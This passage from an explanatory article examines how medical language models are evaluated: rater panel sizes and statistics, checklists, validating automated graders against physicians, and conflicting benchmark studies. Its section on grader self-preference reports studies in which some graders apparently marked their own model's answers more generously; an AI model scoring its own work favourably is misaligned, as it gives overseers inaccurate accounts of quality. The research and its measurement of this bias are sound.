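$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{physician}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{left over}}}{n}}$$

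With HealthBench's variances, 200 ratings from two physicians give a standard error of √(0.0043/2 + 0.1477/200), or about 0.054, and a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate. The same number of ratings from ten physicians gives a standard error of about 0.034 and an interval of about 7 points either side.

| Physicians | 100 ratings | 200 ratings | 1,000 ratings | Unlimited ratings |
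|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

Ten physicians who rate ten cases each give a more precise result (0.044) than two who rate 500 each (0.048). With two physicians, adding cases beyond 1,000 barely improves precision. With 20 physicians and only 100 ratings, the small number of cases limits precision.

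These figures assume that the physicians are a random sample from a population as varied as HealthBench's, that the cases are unrelated, and that both variances apply to the criterion being studied. They also assume that a physician is equally lenient on every criterion, which is doubtful. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that the criterion's share of the variance halved when they allowed leniency to vary by criterion. If the other half (about 0.014) reflects physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, the standard error for 200 ratings rises to about 0.10 with two physicians and 0.05 with ten, which makes the case for a larger panel much stronger.

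Having each case rated only once makes the estimate slightly more precise but leaves no way to measure agreement. It is better to have two physicians both rate the same 100 cases, because this shows whether they agree and, using the rough split of the leftover variation above, raises the standard error only from 0.054 to about 0.056.

Published studies are often much smaller than this. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers 142 studies, and those on clinical decision support had a median of two raters and 22 rated outputs. If two physicians judged the same 22 answers, the standard error under the same assumptions would be about 0.08. A measured pass rate of 76% would then be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

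Panels don't seem to have grown much since. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies published up to July 2025 and found that 22 used one or two raters and 25 used three to five. Among the clinical studies, too few raters was the second most common limitation researchers reported, after the subjectivity of human judgement.

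### Leniency cancels and taste doesn't

Many studies compare two models instead of estimating one pass rate. If the same physicians rate both models, their general leniency cancels out. If two physicians rate one model and two others rate the other, variation in leniency alone gives the difference in pass rates a standard error of 6.6 points, however many cases they judge.

A physician who likes long, structured answers will favour the model that writes them in case after case. Adding cases measures this preference more precisely but doesn't cancel it out.

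Suppose two models are equally popular overall, but how often individual raters choose the first model varies, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). One rater might choose it 65% of the time and another 35%. The table shows the standard error of the first model's win rate after 400 verdicts on different cases.

| Raters | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|
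| 2 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.053 |
| 400, one verdict each | 0.025 |

Software that treats all the verdicts as independent will report 0.025 in every row. With two raters, the reported confidence interval would be less than a quarter of the correct width.

The two family-medicine clinicians in the hospital study by Nagar and colleagues are an extreme example of disagreement. If one preferred the model about 80% of the time and the other about 13%, the difference between them gives their average a standard error of about 34 percentage points. The published 95% interval, from 41% to 55%, doesn't account for this uncertainty.

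### Why hundreds of verdicts can be worth fifty

Verdicts also come in clusters when several questions concern one patient. Nagar and colleagues drew up to four questions from each hospital admission. If the model misreads a patient's kidney disease, it may get the question about drug doses wrong and the one about scans as well. Statisticians convert clustered verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

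$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of verdicts in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts in the same cluster. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only as an example, 400 verdicts on 100 patients give about as much information as 210 independent ones.

The same formula applies to raters. HealthBench's figures imply a correlation of only about 0.03 (0.0043 divided by 0.152) between two verdicts by one physician on the same criterion. But if two physicians give 100 verdicts each, their 200 verdicts provide only as much information as about 53 independent ones. If ten physicians gave 20 verdicts each, the 200 would be equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

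Ignoring clusters can produce p-values that are far too small. If a hospital requires 76% of answers to meet a criterion, and two physicians pass 80% of 10,000 answers, a test that treats the verdicts as independent gives a p-value of about 10<sup>−20</sup>. A test that allows for differences between physicians gives about 0.39, because two slightly lenient physicians could easily produce the extra four percentage points.

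A p-value accounts only for the sources of random variation included in the test. Nagar and colleagues report p < 10<sup>−300</sup> for their model's lead over GPT-5 on rubric scores, but a single automated grader assigned all the scores, so we can't tell from the p-value whether another grader would agree.

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether the wording of a criterion or the length of an answer affected disagreement. Because their 29,511 cases covered only 34 criteria, they clustered the standard errors by criterion. After this correction, the criterion's word count (p = 0.21) and the answer's length (p = 0.34) were no longer significant. Only the share of judgemental language in the criterion remained significant (p = 0.005), and its effect was small.

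### Mixed models and resampling

A mixed model handles these clusters by giving each source of variation its own term:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{model} + \text{patient} + \text{case} + \text{rater} + (\text{rater} \times \text{model}) + \text{remainder}$$

The "model" term is the difference between language models that the study is designed to measure. The terms for patients, cases and raters are random effects, so the analysis treats the people and cases in the study as samples from larger groups. The rater term covers differences in leniency, and the rater × model term covers differences in taste. Leaving out the rater × model term makes the interval falsely narrow again. For yes/no verdicts, researchers normally use a logistic version, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

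Resampling needs fewer assumptions and is easier to explain. To find the interval for a win rate, a program draws patients at random from the study, with replacement, until it has as many as the study did. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all. All of a patient's questions are included each time that patient is drawn. The program draws raters in the same way, keeps the verdicts that the drawn raters gave on the drawn patients (counting duplicates as often as they occur), and recalculates the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the program draws single verdicts instead, it breaks up the clusters and makes the interval too narrow.

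Neither method is adequate for a study with only two raters. A mixed model has to estimate how much physicians vary from one difference between two people, and may estimate the variation as zero if the two happen to rate alike. Resampling can produce only three panels: the first rater twice, the second twice, or one of each. Researchers with two raters should report each rater's results separately and make no claim about physicians in general.

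The t-test was the most common statistical method in the review of 142 studies, appearing in 17 of them, and none of the 11 most common entries was a mixed model. The review also mistakenly lists t-tests as a way to measure agreement between raters. A t-test compares averages, and two raters can have the same average while disagreeing about every answer.

### What a report should state

Readers can check for these problems only if a paper reports who rated what. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review, found that only 97 of 137 early studies (70.8%) reported even the number of raters. Several guidelines now list what researchers should report, though none covers everything.

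TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for studies that develop or test language models in healthcare. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the raters' qualifications, relevant demographics, instructions and agreement. Researchers who had data labelled must also state how many people labelled it and what proportion was labelled by more than one person. The published checklist has no item on blinding or on how researchers chose the sample size.

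*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The checklist covers the number and characteristics of the raters, whether they knew which chatbot they were judging, and how the researchers set the sample size. It doesn't cover agreement between raters, and the paper explains sample size mainly as the number of chatbot responses, so a study with 1,000 responses and one rater could satisfy that item. Researchers who use physicians as raters would do well to complete both checklists.

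The 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) cover the number of raters better than either newer checklist. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* explains that researchers following GRRAS should report how they sampled both subjects and raters, and how many of each they included. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the plan for a literature review that will inform a replacement, GRRAS-COSMIN, so the 2011 version is the one to use for now.

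The review of 142 studies proposes its own framework, QUEST, which is more a guide to running an evaluation than a reporting checklist. It recommends blinding raters and defining every point on the scale for them.

TRIPOD-LLM and CHART are both living guidelines, updated as the field changes. TRIPOD-LLM's panel planned to meet every three months, and Gallifant and colleagues ask researchers to cite the version they used. CHART's steering group planned to review the guideline every six months until 2026 and to reconsider that timetable by the end of the year.

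Completing a checklist doesn't guarantee that a study is sound, and both checklists state that they aren't tools for judging quality. Neither has a specific item on how many verdicts each rater gave or whether the confidence intervals allow for clusters. Only TRIPOD-LLM covers the number of patients the cases came from, and only when a study uses patient data. A paper can report most of this in two sentences: "Ten physicians each rated 40 of 300 answers about 100 patients, and 100 of the answers had two raters. We calculated the intervals by resampling patients and physicians." It should also include a table of each physician's results, so that readers can see whether one or two people account for the finding.

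## Checking automated graders against physicians

Ten physicians can rate a few hundred answers between them, but a benchmark may need thousands rated, and thousands more for every new model. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* paid senior clinicians in Rwanda about $9.17 for each answer they rated, so 10,000 answers would cost about $92,000. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) paid about 12 cents an answer for the most expensive automated grader it tested, or roughly $1,200 for 10,000. Many teams therefore use their physicians to validate an automated grader, which then rates most of the answers.

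To validate a grader, researchers have at least two physicians score each output in a sample, and the grader scores the same outputs using the same rubric. They check whether the grader agrees with the physicians as well as the physicians agree with one another. A kappa of 0.6 between the grader and the physicians is a good result if the physicians also reach 0.6 with one another, but a poor one if they reach 0.9.

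*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) had ten physicians and nine automated graders mark short answers to German exam questions as correct or incorrect. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. It rose to 0.709 when the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, because a majority is less erratic than any one of its members. The best automated grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' majority. That is above 0.612 but just below 0.709, which is the fairer standard because it also compares one rater with a majority.

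### The same rubric, different scores

Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave across seven studies, and released most of them as a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. The physicians scored 5,250 responses written by 160 clinicians and nine models. The researchers gave the published rubrics to several models and compared the models' scores with the physicians'. They also trained a small grader called PrecepTron.

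The table shows how often two scores roughly matched. For the two diagnosis tasks, this means they differed by at most one point on a scale from 0 to 5. For the others, it means they differed by at most 10% of the maximum score.

| Task | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published NEJM cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
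| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Questions about managing patients | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

None of the three general-purpose models matched the physicians on the published cases or on managing patients. Claude also fell far short on diagnostic reasoning, and Gemini fell slightly short on the emergency patients. GPT-5 fell short on all five tasks, though by only one or two points on two of them.

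Much of the disagreement arose because some models graded more harshly than physicians. On diagnostic reasoning, physicians gave an average of 74% of the available marks, as did Gemini, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A grader that is 15 points too harsh will seldom come within 10% of a physician's score, even if it ranks the answers correctly. Researchers can't fix this with one correction per model, because the bias changes with the task. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases (71%, against 88% for physicians) and the most lenient on the emergency patients (82%, against 78%).

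These percentages also overstate how good a grader is on easy cases. Physicians' scores for the published cases averaged about 4.4 out of 5. A grader that gave every list of diagnoses a 4 without reading it would count as agreeing with every physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

### Learning one panel's taste

PrecepTron is the open model Qwen3-32B, further trained on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, so patient data can stay in the hospital. On diagnostic reasoning, training on 93 scored responses to two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable. With five examples, agreement on the consultation notes fell from 76% to 67% for the model without the further training.

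PrecepTron reached or exceeded the physicians' agreement on three of the five tasks by the measure in the table, but only on the published cases by weighted kappa (0.71, against 0.68 between physicians). On the emergency patients, training raised its percent agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, below the physicians' 0.66. The physicians' figures are also a lenient standard, because Buckley and colleagues compared physicians with one another but graders with the physicians' final or average score. If two physicians have a kappa of 0.66, a third who is equally reliable should reach about 0.72 against their average. Claude exceeded that on the emergency patients, with a kappa of 0.77, but PrecepTron did not.

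The researchers then used PrecepTron to rescore the responses from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. It reproduced the main finding of each study. These findings included GPT-4's high accuracy on difficult published cases and its scores, which were at least as high as those of physicians who used conventional resources.

This result shows that the original panels applied a standard consistent enough for a small model to learn from a few cases. It also lets researchers test a new model against an old study without recruiting a new panel, which may be stricter or more lenient. But it doesn't show that the standard was right, or that other physicians would have reached the same findings. If a panel gave too much credit for long lists of diagnoses, a grader trained on its scores would do the same and appear to confirm the result. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge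 this, and suggest that PrecepTron's generous score in one of their experiments may reflect lenient physicians.

A better test of the findings would be to train one grader on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then rescore the same study with both. If the two graders led to different conclusions, the findings would depend on the choice of panel. The researchers propose such swaps but haven't yet reported one.

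### A jury for South African hospital cases

Averaging the scores of several graders might cancel out their individual quirks. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) built a "jury" from Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Panels of two specialists agreed on their own diagnosis for each of 300 cases from South African public hospitals. The panels then scored 330 diagnoses by models and ward doctors, rating the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and safety from 1 to 5. The jury scored the same diagnoses and was given the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.

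The jury ranked diagnoses in roughly the same order as the panels but scored them lower, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the score that physicians typically gave to diagnoses with that raw score. For example, if the panels gave an average of 3.1 to diagnoses that a grader scored 2, every 2 would become 3.1. The method's only constraint is that corrected scores can never fall as raw scores rise.

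When the researchers tested the correction on diagnoses they had not used to fit it, the average gap disappeared. The typical error fell from 1.4 points to 1.0 for the main diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety. An error of a point or more is large on a five-point scale, so the corrected scores are much better for comparing models over hundreds of cases than for judging one patient's diagnosis.

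A second set of physicians rescored 30 of the diagnoses, and on almost every measure the corrected jury agreed with the original panels at least as well as these physicians did. The comparison favored the jury, because it had been adjusted to the original panels' scoring habits using about 300 scores, while the second physicians had no similar guidance.

Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the panel rated a diagnosis as harmful (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error in 4.2% of the harmful diagnoses (4 of about 95) and the second physicians in 16.7% (probably 2 of 12, since they saw only 30 diagnoses in total). The researchers estimated a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower.

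That probability doesn't account for the jury's tendency to score too low. The researchers calculated these rates from the uncorrected scores, and a grader that marks everything almost a point too low will seldom score a dangerous diagnosis three points too high, but it will raise more false alarms. The correction generally raises scores, so the severe-error rate needs to be recalculated afterwards.

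Using three graders didn't reduce severe errors either. In eight cases at least one grader made such an error, and in five of those a majority did. Some of the errors had simple causes. In one case, the panel thought a stroke needed different care because the patient was young, but nobody had told the graders the patient's age. In another, the panel mistakenly marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which was on the list.

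### Local clinicians in Rwanda

In a harder test, Williams and colleagues had six clinicians and five automated graders score answers to questions asked by Rwandan community health workers. Both groups scored the answers, which came from models and other local clinicians, from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria. The researchers called a grader equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

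Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the individual models, reaching four of the 11 criteria. Google's MedGemma reached three, GPT-5 two, Gemini 2.5 Pro one and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS none. A jury with weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores reached five, but a jury with equal weights reached only one.

Even four may overstate Claude's success, because this test compares only average scores. The mean kappa between a grader and a clinician was only 0.22. The clinicians didn't agree closely with one another either (0.32), but the graders agreed with one another more (0.53), so agreement among graders wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy here.

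GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria and Gemini was too lenient on eight. A correction like the South African one could reduce these errors, but no correction can help with the criterion on demographic bias (bias against groups of patients). The graders gave nearly every one of about 3,000 answers a perfect score on it, including some in which local clinicians saw a problem, so the scores contain almost no information about which answers are biased.

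Claude's scores matched the clinicians' most closely overall, but they also rose strongly with answer length. A one-standard-deviation increase in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, compared with 1.20 for the clinicians. Most automated graders were also less accurate when the answers were in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, and MedGemma's accuracy fell the most.

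OpenAI had reported much better results on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. Williams and colleagues say the rubrics may be one reason. HealthBench graders judge whether an answer meets a specific requirement, yes or no, whereas graders using the Rwandan rubric score something as broad as understanding of local context. The Rwandan team also used simple prompts without local guidelines, and acknowledges that a fuller prompt might have narrowed the gap.

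### One grader, two opposite rankings

But a yes/no rubric doesn't guarantee good agreement. In the hospital study by Nagar and colleagues, Qwen3-32B and the clinicians marked CLR-voyance-8B's answers against the same criteria. Qwen3-32B's kappa with the clinicians was only 0.42, compared with 0.70 between the clinicians. The paper calls 0.42 "substantial", but it is moderate. Agreement was highest on accuracy (0.53) and lowest on communication (0.24). Neither larger models nor five worked examples in the prompt improved agreement.

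This matters because Qwen3-32B also produced the rubric scores in the paper's main result, 84.9% for CLR-voyance-8B and 77.8% for GPT-5. Averaging over thousands of cases would mostly cancel out random marking errors, but not a consistent preference for the kind of answer that Qwen3-32B's own rubrics reward.

The researchers also asked five automated graders to choose the better answer in pairs where both surgeons had preferred CLR-voyance-8B to GPT-5. The published percentages fit 22 such pairs, with Qwen3-32B choosing GPT-5's answer in 20. Qwen3-32B had ranked CLR-voyance-8B first when marking criteria, but it favored GPT-5 when asked for a preference, though on a much smaller set of cases. Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers about how robust it was.

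### Do graders favour their own answers?

GPT-5 chose its own answer in all 22 of those pairs, which Nagar and colleagues call self-preference. But GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which is from a different company, each chose GPT-5's answer 20 times. The simpler explanation seems to be that most graders liked GPT-5's answers more than the surgeons did. In the obesity cohort, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' shared choices 72% of the time. It could not have done so by always choosing its own answer, because the clinicians chose GPT-5's answer in only 17 of their 27 agreed pairs.

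Buckley and colleagues had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each score answers by all three models on four tasks, and found no systematic self-preference. Rouillard and colleagues found that graders scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher, after allowing for how harsh each grader was.

Philipp and colleagues found the opposite. Four of the five graders they tested marked their own answers correct more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But this comparison can't separate self-preference from leniency, because a grader that is generous to everyone will also be generous to itself. To separate them, researchers need to know how the grader treats other models' answers:

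$$\text{self-preference} = (s_{AA} - s_{CA}) - (s_{AB} - s_{CB})$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the average score that grader A gives to model B's answers, and C is a grader unrelated to either. Suppose A gives its own answers 80 and B's answers 70, while C gives A's answers 70 and B's answers 60. A scores both sets 10 points higher than C does, so its self-preference is zero.

Part of the German result may still be real. A model that has learned a false fact can write it in an answer and then mark that answer correct, even if it doesn't recognise its own style. The effect should be smaller when the rubric is explicit or the grader must follow a reference answer, as in the South African study. The German graders also saw a reference answer, but were told to use it only for orientation. Differences between the models could also explain the conflicting results, since the German study used several small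 ones.

An automated grader may favor outputs from its own model family, though the evidence doesn't support assuming that every grader does. Researchers can easily avoid this risk by choosing a grader from a family that isn't in the comparison. Where that is impossible, they can check whether the ranking changes with a different grader.

### What a grader can take over

Graders can compare diagnoses with a known diagnosis, and short factual answers with a reference, once a panel has checked them on that task. They can probably also mark specific yes/no criteria, but the check is still needed because the results from HealthBench and the hospital study differ so much. Physicians still have to supply the reference or approve the rubric, but only once per case. In South Africa, the jury used the panels' diagnoses for 300 cases to score about 3,000 further diagnoses.

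Graders can also help researchers decide which cases physicians should review first. When the South African jury found that models' diagnoses clashed dangerously with the ward's, the specialists were more likely to conclude that the ward's diagnosis was wrong. But a grader may not refer difficult cases to physicians on its own. In the German study, the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while the two graders that agreed best with the physicians never declined. Physicians should therefore also review a random sample of the grader's confident verdicts.

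Physicians still need to judge how to manage a patient, how well an answer communicates, which of two sound answers is better, and whether advice suits local patients. They should also have the final say on whether any answer that will affect care is safe. If its severe-error rate held elsewhere, the jury would pass about 42 of every 1,000 harmful diagnoses as safe. That may be fewer than a hurried physician would pass, but the comparison is based on about a dozen harmful diagnoses.

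A good result on one criterion doesn't justify using a grader for the others. Bokov and colleagues therefore tuned separate instructions for each criterion, using physicians' ratings of 80 cases, and kept another 30 for checking. For a new task, Buckley and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 physician-scored responses, including poor ones. If all the responses come from a strong model, nearly all the scores will be high, and the researchers won't learn whether the grader can recognise a bad answer. A newer model can also make mistakes that the grader wasn't tested on, so physicians need to score at least a small fresh sample from each new model.

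## Benchmark scores, expert judgement and hospital practice

A high benchmark score can mislead hospitals because physicians may disagree with the automated grader's scores, and patients may not benefit from answers that physicians like. Even a grader that matches its physician panel perfectly can only predict what physicians think of a model's text, so hospitals also need to know whether the model would help their patients.

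### Three tests of the same five systems

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues. They compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools built for clinicians. Each system answered 500 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench. The researchers then added Google's AI search summaries to the comparison and tested the systems on 100 queries that staff at the hospital group NYU Langone had typed into its private version of ChatGPT. Twelve blinded clinicians rated these answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, with three clinicians rating each answer.

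The benchmark scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The panel averages come from the *Peer Review File*, in which the journal published the referees' reports and the authors' replies.

| System | MedQA, correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Panel, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
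| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

The general models led at every stage. Among the five systems evaluated on all three tests, the order changed only on HealthBench, where GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini. The panel ranked Gemini first again, but its scores for the three general models didn't differ significantly.

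The gaps between models changed much more than their ranking. Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA and by 14.4 points on HealthBench. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench, but that lead disappeared when clinicians did the rating. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.2 and HealthBench, which may have helped its model, but the questions also differed. Most HealthBench conversations involve laypeople, while the clinician panel's queries came from hospital staff.

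The benchmark stages also put the clinical tools at a disadvantage, because the researchers collected the tools' answers between September and November 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. The clinicians rated only answers from February, so the panel's result doesn't have this flaw.

### What the referees wanted

The first manuscript, submitted in December 2025, had no physician panel. GPT-4.1 was the only grader of the HealthBench answers, and GPT-5 scored highest. One referee objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark, the grader and the winning model, and wrote that the lack of any blinded physician evaluation "severely weakens confidence in the reported performance differences". The editor also asked for a blinded clinician evaluation. The researchers then created the NYU test and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three graders.

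Those three graders were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same general models the study was testing. The referee called this better but still circular, and asked for the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The paper now does so and describes HealthBench as supplementary.

The researchers queried the general models through programming interfaces, but the clinical tools had no public ones, so the researchers typed the questions into those tools' websites. The referee suggested at least matching the length or format of the answers. The researchers declined because layout and length are part of the product that clinicians see. That is a good reason if a hospital is choosing between products, but it means the study can't show whether the clinical tools contain less medical knowledge.

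Using the website may also have lowered the tools' scores. Whenever Wu and colleagues tested a clinical product both by hand and through a programming interface, the results by hand were worse. They ran the two tests on different dates, though, so an update could explain some of the gap.

The referee also wanted a systematic list of errors. The authors gave one or more labels to each of 101 optional notes that raters had written about low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence received 52 of the 153 labels, compared with 8 for Gemini. Of the 52, 13 were for disorganised answers, 15 for incomplete clinical content and 12 for leaving out safety-critical information. The authors' table suggests that missing content was at least as large a problem as poor communication, although they had concluded from OpenEvidence's low clarity score (2.84) that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

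UpToDate's low average is harder to interpret, because the tool refused to answer 19% of the queries. If the clinicians gave each refusal a 1 on every quality, its actual answers averaged about 3.68, roughly level with Gemini's. If they left refusals out, the answers averaged 3.17. The difference could change which tool a hospital buys, since a hospital might reasonably prefer one that refuses some questions and answers the rest well.

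### Agreement about systems and about answers

Vishwanath and colleagues describe the agreement between their raters as strong, with a Kendall's W of 0.651. This figure compares the 12 clinicians' rankings of the six systems, not their scores for single answers. The published P value confirms this, because it is the one that the usual test gives for 12 raters and six systems:

$$\chi^2 = m(n-1)W = 12 \times 5 \times 0.651 \approx 39.1$$

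With five degrees of freedom, this gives P = 2.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

The clinicians agreed much less on single answers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, depending on which quality they were rating. Their scores were within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale where most scores are 3 or 4.

Both results can be true because each clinician rated about 150 answers, or 25 per system. One clinician may give an answer a 4 and another a 3 for no deep reason, but most of this noise cancels out over 25 answers. W is therefore relevant to a hospital choosing which system to buy, while alpha is the relevant measure for a hospital that plans to have one clinician approve each answer.

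W also doesn't show that the clinicians agreed on the best system. If all 12 had ranked the three general models above the other three systems, but ordered the systems within each group at random, W would have been about 0.79. The actual value is lower, so agreement about the two groups is enough to explain it.

### A second panel with the opposite result

Later in June 2026, Feng and colleagues asked a larger panel of 149 US physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions from their own specialties. The panel preferred OpenEvidence, whose win rate for accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points. The same difference was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical utility, completeness, verifiability and source quality, where its margin was largest (38.8 points). Vishwanath and colleagues didn't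 assess citations, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The contradiction may arise partly because the questions came from users of different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the physician Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence to look up something simple, like a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

But the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also had their physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still came first, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, it had scored far below the general models on questions from the same benchmark.

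GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude also generally put OpenEvidence first when Feng and colleagues asked them to make the same paired comparisons as the physicians, so a difference between physicians and automated graders doesn't explain the conflicting results either. The remaining possible explanations include the form of the judgement (a rubric or a direct comparison), newer versions of most of the systems, and the programming interface through which Feng and colleagues accessed OpenEvidence.

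Answer length probably contributed to GPT-5.5's last place. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system tended to win on accuracy when its answer was longer.

Neither study is free of conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the participating physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those without accounts. The company accuses the NYU researchers of hiding a conflict. According to Spichak, it says that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the results and says that they disclosed relevant interests as the rules require.

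Blinding the raters doesn't remove these concerns, because researchers choose the questions, the versions and the settings before any rater sees an answer. A fairly easy test would be for the NYU clinicians to rate the answers that Feng and colleagues have published. If they preferred the general models again, the difference would come from the raters or the rating method. Outsiders can't yet run the reverse test, because the NYU team has released only sample questions.

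The hospital study by Nagar and colleagues had a similar problem. Its rubric gave a single ranking, but the comparison produced a large win among surgeons and near parity among family-medicine clinicians. A benchmark can't predict how physicians in general will judge a model's outputs if two panels of physicians disagree.

### Questions that benchmarks rarely ask

A benchmark may also predict a panel's verdict poorly because it covers different patients and tasks. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. They had GPT-5.2 label each query by topic, purpose, patient group and other features. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 queries and found 97% of the labels reasonable. After the researchers removed questions asked by health professionals, 18,707 queries remained.

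Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the queries, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. Preventive care made up 2.7% of queries and 23% of visits. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from a medical record in only 0.6% (110 queries). Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 queries, but only nine were in the newest group of benchmarks, which includes HealthBench's conversations. Most of the others came from posts on a medical forum.

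Some of these comparisons are imprecise. People may ask a chatbot about a new rash and see a doctor about their blood pressure, so a good consumer benchmark needn't match a clinic's mix of cases. The paper reports that only 4.6% of queries concerned people over 65, but this counts only queries that made the person's age clear, so some of the remaining "standard adults" may be 80-year-olds who didn't mention their age.

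The shortage of record text in the benchmarks matters most for hospitals, because a ward tool has to read notes, medication lists and scan reports. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks provide almost no evidence on whether models do worse on such material. They propose that every benchmark come with a description of its queries, much as a drug trial describes its patients.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

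NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from 100 electronic consultations, measures the potential for harm in a model's recommendations, which a general quality score can miss. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly inappropriate to clearly appropriate, reserving the ends of the scale for choices that could cause severe harm. An automated grader then checked which actions each model recommended. Its kappa with physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

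In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's advice was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice was to go ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

In NOHARM, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical tools, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The NYU panel found no significant difference between systems in harmful content, but with 100 questions and few flags, it could have missed a real difference. Raters may also find it easier to flag a dangerous sentence than to notice that a necessary test is missing, whereas the NOHARM grader works from a list of what an answer should include.

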